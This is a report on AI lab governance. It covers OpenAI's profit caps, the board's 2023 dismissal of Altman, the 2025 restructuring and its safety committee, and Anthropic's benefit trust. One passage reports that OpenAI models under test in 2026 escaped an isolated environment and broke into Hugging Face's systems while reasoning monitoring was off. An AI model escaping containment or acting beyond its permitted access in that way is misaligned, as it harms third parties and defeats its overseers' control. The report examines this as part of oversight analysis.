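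The 2019 rules were also meant to limit financial influence on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had no say in who sat on the board, and even Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion by 2023, had no seat.

### How the profit cap worked

The profit cap was a multiple of what each investor had put in. For the first investors the multiple was 100.

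Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under the 100-times cap, so she can receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would otherwise earn $3 billion, the nonprofit gets the remaining $2 billion. If it would earn $600 million, she keeps all of it. The table compares this with a six-times cap, which Microsoft later accepted on most of its money.

| What the $10 million stake would otherwise earn | Investor's share, 100-times cap | Nonprofit's share, 100-times cap | Investor's share, 6-times cap | Nonprofit's share, 6-times cap |
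|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing |
| $600 million | $600 million | Nothing | $60 million | $540 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $60 million | $2.94 billion |

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower caps on investors' returns in later rounds, and it negotiated the caps with each investor. Microsoft's cap was 20 times its $1 billion investment in 2019, and six times its investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Those caps add up to $92 billion. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of the same amount, according to GeekWire's report of testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

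The multiples fell, but the amounts Microsoft could take before the nonprofit received any excess became very large. The memo also described a 20% annual increase in the cap from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an email that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. According to the same filing, the nonprofit would get 2% of OpenAI's profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. Musk's lawyers chose these details to make OpenAI look greedy, though Nadella confirmed the figures in the memo. He also stressed that Microsoft could have lost everything. OpenAI removed the caps on Microsoft's returns in its 2025 restructuring.

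Caps this high hardly affected anyone's incentives in 2023. Investors and employees would gain from almost any plausible rise in OpenAI's value, as they would at an ordinary startup.

### The case against Altman

Most of the evidence about the dismissal came out through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

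In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he waited until several directors had left and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

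At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her account with the other people named in it, and testified that doing so hadn't occurred to him.

McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

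- Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that a safety board had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, which the directors came to doubt.
- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that board's review.
- He had not told the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He had told a colleague, falsely by her account, that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
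- He had said that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary, which screenshots seemed to contradict.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board.

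### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote because they were only half the board. On Friday the four directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

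Over the weekend the executives told the board that unless Altman returned, OpenAI would be destroyed and its mission defeated. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever opposed the merger with Anthropic, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

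On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It also replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch. Nadella then offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept that offer. More than 750 of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. The signers objected to the process behind the dismissal and complained that the board had replaced its interim chief executive within two days.

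When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price, or perhaps at all, if most of the staff left.

Late on November 21, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

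### What the review found

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to solve a management problem and not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

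The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust and says that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involved safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews but did not think the products were dangerous. Even so, the summary separates trust from safety too sharply, because a nonprofit board that exists partly to make AI safe can't oversee safety if it doesn't trust what it hears about safety reviews.

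The review's independence is also open to some doubt, because the directors who commissioned it gained their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had worried about Taylor's ability to be impartial toward Altman, who had earlier proposed Taylor for the board. But Sutskever, who had less reason than Altman to defend the new board, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

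### Why legal control was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not stop other employees from leaving. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, and skilled AI researchers had plenty of other offers. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, and Microsoft already had rights to much of the rest. By contrast, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, the factories, patents and drugs stayed with the company.

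The employees' equity gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back. While Microsoft was discussing hiring them, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages more than $30 million across about 770 employees, although senior people must have held much more than recent hires. OpenAI had created this equity in 2019 to attract talent, but it also meant that the people the mission depended on would lose a great deal of money if the board let the company fail.

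None of this proves that the employees signed for the money. Some admired Altman, others feared for their work, and public displays of loyalty on social media must have made refusing uncomfortable. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). An employee who believed that could have signed to protect the mission, the value of their shares, or both.

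Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (The Next Web, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*), and the 2023 agreement gave it rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. Staff who moved could therefore have continued much of the same work on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could have managed without OpenAI's directors. During the crisis Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial he explained that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the interface through which customers use the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant (Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He said he had been trying to reassure people that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

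Nadella also objected to two possible replacements for them, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. That was legally true because Microsoft had no vote, but the board could not easily ignore him when its staff were about to move to Microsoft.

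The nonprofit's last resort was to let the company collapse. Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI sounded reckless to the executives, but a charity created to make AI safe might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. However, the collapse would not have stopped the research. Hundreds of researchers would have resumed it at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, where the nonprofit would have had no control over them. Even directors who cared only about the mission therefore had good reason to settle.

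### Bad structure or bad execution?

Critics of the structure argue that any board that dismissed a popular chief executive would have met the same revolt. McCauley was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018 because she thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But she testified that the structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed (Piedmont Exedra). The directors had no staff of their own to investigate Altman and no independent source of money or computing power. By 2023, the company's employees and main partner stood to lose heavily if the board used its strongest power, which was to dismiss the chief executive.

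Others think the board's power to dismiss Altman could have worked, but the directors used it badly. Nadella, who received no details of why they had dismissed Altman, thought the board was "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto (2026)). He was not neutral, but some board members conceded much of the criticism. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or consulted Microsoft. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgment for someone who had worked with them for years.

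The board's most damaging mistake was probably failing to secure Murati's support. The directors made her interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision, and she did not tell her staff that her own complaints had helped cause it. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

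Yet the directors had a reason to be secretive. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to "make them disappear". According to Toner, Altman had tried in April 2023 to remove D'Angelo from the board over a conflict of interest that did not meet the directors' agreed definition, and had helped to deadlock the search for new members. A board that includes the chief executive and gets most of its information from him can't easily investigate him in the open, so some of the bad execution resulted from the board's structure.

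The behavior of people who knew the evidence against Altman helps separate the two explanations. Sutskever and Murati knew it better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, not because he had stopped believing his memo. This suggests that publishing the memo on Monday would not have saved the board. Their signatures are weaker evidence about Friday, when Murati could still have explained the decision to her colleagues before they organized against it.

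Employees' private messages from the first hours, before Microsoft made its offer, would be better evidence. If employees were mostly asking what Altman had done, a frank answer might have persuaded many of them to stay. If they were already discussing the share sale, it probably would not have. The order of signatures could also help, since early ones from recent hires with little equity would count against the financial explanation. The final total is weak evidence because almost everyone signed. Microsoft's internal messages might show whether Nadella would have accepted a new chief executive if the board had given him a week's notice and its reasons.

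The clearest test would be a second dismissal at a similar company, after a documented inquiry and with a willing successor in place. If a revolt still reversed the dismissal, that would be strong evidence against the structure. If the dismissal held, the OpenAI directors would look much more responsible for their failure, although they would still have needed cooperation that Murati and Microsoft were free to refuse.

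## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring change, and has it been kept?

OpenAI's restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the PBC's directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. By December 2026, OpenAI had kept most of the promises that outsiders can easily check. There is little public evidence about whether it has kept the more important ones, which concern the reasons for its decisions and the work of a committee that meets in private.

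### How the nonprofit nearly lost control

In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. On December 27, OpenAI (2024) published a plan under which a PBC with ordinary shares would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own some of those shares, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, and would fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

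Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the public benefit corporation too much room to become a normal company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

OpenAI could not easily restructure over the objections of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both states supervise charities. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California's Rob Bonta also investigated. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) promised that the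 nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain immediately pointed out a gap in that promise. The old operating agreement had put the mission first, but by default a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests. The nonprofit could therefore keep the right to appoint the board while the mission lost its priority, unless the new company's charter preserved that priority.

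The attorneys general secured part of the change through two documents that contain nearly the same list of about 20 commitments. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Mint.

### Class N stock and the six approvals

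The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring. Because Class N is separate, new investors can dilute that ordinary stake without affecting the Foundation's right to choose the PBC's directors.

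The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for Class B shares
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

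Requiring approval for changes to the mission prevents Alder's investors from deleting the antibiotics mission without the trustee's consent, which they could probably have done otherwise.

The Foundation's six approval rights protect the structure but don't cover ordinary business decisions. The PBC can launch a product, sell advertising, sign a military contract or raise its prices without the Foundation's approval. If the Foundation objects to such a decision, it has to persuade or replace the directors, unless the matter concerns safety or security.

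Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, but of no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own stake makes such a vote hard to win. If it voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, assuming one vote per share. With a 15% stake, the figure would be about 78%. Even if the vote succeeded, only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

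Dismissing the chief executive became harder. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk, according to which the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. With eight such directors, six would have to agree. The Foundation could still force a dismissal by first replacing directors who refused, but doing so would warn the chief executive.

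### The mission-only rule

The memorandum's most unusual term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide "safety and security issues". They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On all other issues, the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC applies.

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn $2 billion in its first three months. Testers find that it sometimes helps users break into computer systems, and engineers need three months to fix the problem. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $2 billion against the danger to the public and release the model immediately. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the $2 billion and have to decide whether humanity would be better off with the model now or in three months.

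Yet they might still reach the same answer. A director could argue that an early release serves the mission because the revenue would pay for safety research, or because a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule excludes shareholders' gains as a reason, but it doesn't clearly exclude making money as a means to the mission. Directors of ordinary companies defend spending on the public by saying that it will eventually bring in profit, and OpenAI's directors can similarly defend seeking profit by saying that it will serve the mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, comes close to this argument in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), where he writes that the new structure makes the mission and commercial success advance together.

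The scope of "safety and security" is also uncertain. The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, though it makes clear that it includes everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does. The phrase plainly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law, a contract with the Pentagon, or the decision to train a larger model six months sooner. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly extending to lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission.

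Two unpublished documents would answer some of these questions. One is a resolution of the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024, which sets out the SSC's authority. The other is a contract in which the PBC gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but does not have to make it public.

A separate argument, about how OpenAI's tax returns describe its mission, matters less. The return for 2023 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the return for 2024 left out "safely". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, treats this as removing safety from the nonprofit's mission. But the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a description on a tax form can't amend. OpenAI had also changed the description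 six times in nine filings, according to Fortune (2026). The deletion may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't change the directors' legal duties.

### What the SSC can stop

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can require safety measures, in the memorandum's words, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

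The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The chair can attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives whatever the PBC's directors receive. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the restructuring. The memorandum has no similar rule for the committee's other members, who may sit on both boards.

It is unclear whether the SSC can stop a model before OpenAI plans to release it. The text gives the committee oversight of development, which seems to let it require measures such as better isolation during testing. But the strongest measure specified in the text is halting a release, and a company can also cause harm with a model it is still training or using only internally, as OpenAI did in 2026.

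### What the nonprofit gave up

The final agreement left the nonprofit much better off than the December 2024 plan would have, but worse off than it had been under the old structure. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes, on every question | No | Only on safety and security |
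| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and removes directors; SSC approval on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None beyond its shares | None beyond its powers over directors and safety |
| Profits above the cap | To the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |

The old caps were high, but they would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit if OpenAI had become extremely profitable. In exchange for giving them up, the nonprofit received its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, which could bias the SSC when it reviews a release. The Foundation's ordinary shares create the same incentive, since they also gain value when a product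 sells well.

The nonprofit also lost some of its authority over AGI. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technology was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and since Microsoft had no rights to it, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Foundation can still try to withhold such a model on safety grounds, but not merely because it thinks selling it would concentrate too much wealth or power, unless that counts as a safety issue.

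The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Delaware's lawyers considered the Charter a key concession. But the promise does not appear in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it doesn't legally bind the company.

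### Nine directors on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. As Foundation directors, the nine have a duty to the mission and the public, but as PBC directors they must also weigh the shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security.

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors knew too little about the business and had too few allies in it, and a board of outsiders with no seat at the company could easily repeat that failure. Directors who attend both boards' meetings at least hear what the company plans to do.

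However, the overlap between the two boards makes Class N stock hard to use. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, the people with the power to dismiss them would mostly be the same people. A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the other nine directors to vote with them to remove anyone from the PBC's board, where all nine sit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in a much better position when it forced out most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, because its chair had no seat on the board he wanted to replace.

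Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would protect them from large investors such as Microsoft but do little for the public. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such voting rights could also protect the mission, but that depends on who exercises them.

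The attorneys general tried to reduce the conflict by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take an annual course on their separate duties. Outside lawyers teach it with the PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to oversee. The course may help a conscientious director keep her two roles separate, but it can't make her as independent as someone who serves on only one board.

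Some directors also have business ties with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. The report card calls such deals a pattern of self-dealing. Under the memorandum, the PBC's own board judges whether a director is independent. Shared interests don't prove that anyone steered a contract, but they are a reason to want someone else to make that judgment.

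### The committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 was already evidence against that, and Kolter's testimony adds to it.

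But the testimony came from the committee's own chair, and it doesn't establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or what changed as a result. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists several warnings that OpenAI missed. In late June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. After an internal server crashed on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The system that normally monitors the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only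 after Hugging Face made the attack public.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, largely because of this incident. The rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The rule limits the reasons directors may consider, and a company can make a terrible mistake for reasons that have nothing to do with profit. Employees also seem to have made most of the decisions, and it isn't publicly known whether any director heard about the tests before the attack. The incident is better evidence about the SSC. Either the committee did not know of repeated failures to contain the models, which would mean its oversight of development was weak, or it knew and did not do enough.

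OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and his office can demand answers that campaigners can't.

OpenAI became more cautious afterward. It slowed some training in August and in September paused the training and testing of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. It also dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to meet its safety standards, according to Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*. Directors who consider only the mission could have made these decisions, as one would hope, but so could managers facing investigations and a public outcry.

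### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC's part-time directors oversee a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had hired staff to make grants, the first of them full-time in March, but it had no chief executive. At the trial Taylor, the Foundation's chair, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is strange because the Foundation's most important remaining power is to overrule the PBC on safety.

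The memorandum requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors could fix this by asking for them. They may have asked already, but the agreement that sets out these services is not public.

Christiano's appointment on September 9 gave the committee more expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by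 behavior and results they can verify.

His arrival also gave the Foundation its second director who serves only on its board, seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to take that role, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's. OpenAI added a new director instead, so nobody gave up a seat. Delaware's version requires only that the Foundation have two such directors. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls this the bare minimum.

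In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could supply some of the independent information that part-time directors lack. But their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

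### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment covers 20 commitments. The organization rated OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three. The largest category, with eight commitments, is "presumed compliant", meaning the organization knew of no violation but had no way to check. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the open items.

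The annual report should settle other questions. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report "at least annually" that demonstrates its progress toward the mission, which is stricter than Delaware's ordinary reporting rule for PBCs. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28, 2026, and no report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year can reasonably follow some weeks after the year ends, but that argument will get weaker with each month of delay.

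Until the report appears, OpenAI's public account mostly describes the design. *Our structure* lists the Foundation's powers and says it can replace the PBC's directors at any time. Taylor's announcement calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Neither could include what critics now want to know, such as when the SSC first heard about the escaped models.

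| Commitment | Public evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | It still holds the Class N stock | Met |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Met |
| The SSC can halt or delay releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay | Met, on his word |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the charter; the directors' reasons are private | Disputed |
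| Most of the PBC's directors are independent | Altman is the only employee; several others have business ties | Disputed |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No known oversight staff as of September 2026 | Disputed |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract | Unverifiable |
| Directors on both boards take annual training | No public record | Unverifiable |
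| The PBC obtains the Foundation's approval for the six actions | No known action that would require it | Apparently untested |
| The PBC publishes an annual report on the mission | None apparent by early December 2026 | Open, and arguably late |

### Would Class N stock survive a stock-market listing?

According to Parkiet, OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 and aims to go public in 2027. Altman said in September that it would be the wrong time to go public, partly because of safety concerns. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) also reports that the company has put off its listing until 2027.

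Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's rights when the PBC's shares begin to trade. The Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds Class N stock, and only its own board can decide to give that stock up. The PBC could sell billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares to the public without affecting the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It would generally need the Foundation's written approval to give the new shareholders a vote in electing the board.

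The danger is that the Foundation might agree. Bankers may tell OpenAI that investors would pay more for shares with full voting rights, and nine of the eleven people who would decide for the Foundation also have to consider the PBC's share price. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change that removes its right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights. The same notice is required for a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The memorandum gives him time to object but no veto, so he might have to go to court to stop the change.

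The SSC's approval right is less well protected than the Class N stock because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. The two could presumably agree to amend it, and largely the same people are on both sides. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing. A prospectus would have to describe the rights attached to each class of stock, so investors may get a clear answer before the public does.

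## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control the board?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses its single Class T share to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and, unlike most directors of OpenAI's foundation, do not sit on the board of the company they oversee. But the trust took about 17 months to elect that majority after gaining the right to do so, and its founding terms let a large enough majority of shareholders override it.

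### How Anthropic built the trust

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, planned something like the trust from the start. The documents for the company's first major funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had outside lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and the committee became a trust. Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed another funding round in May 2023 and announced the trust's details that September.

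Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic expected profit and the public interest to coincide in most daily decisions, and it did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them for rare decisions with very high stakes. For example, they could make sure executives had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

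The trust has five seats for voting trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that a Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, whose narrow job is to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board picked the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected new ones since then. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, but they make the final choice. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly decide whether to reelect one another.

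According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that this pay comes to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Trustees therefore gain nothing from a rising share price, but those who want to keep the post have a reason to stay on good terms with the colleagues who vote on whether they stay.

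The trust's power grew in steps that depended on time and fundraising. At first it could elect one of five directors. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by AI Lab Watch, the charter gave the trust the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. Holders of preferred stock and of voting common stock controlled the other two. The board has since grown to seven seats, so a majority is now four. Anthropic started gradually because it thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that a delay would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure.

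### What the trustees can and cannot do

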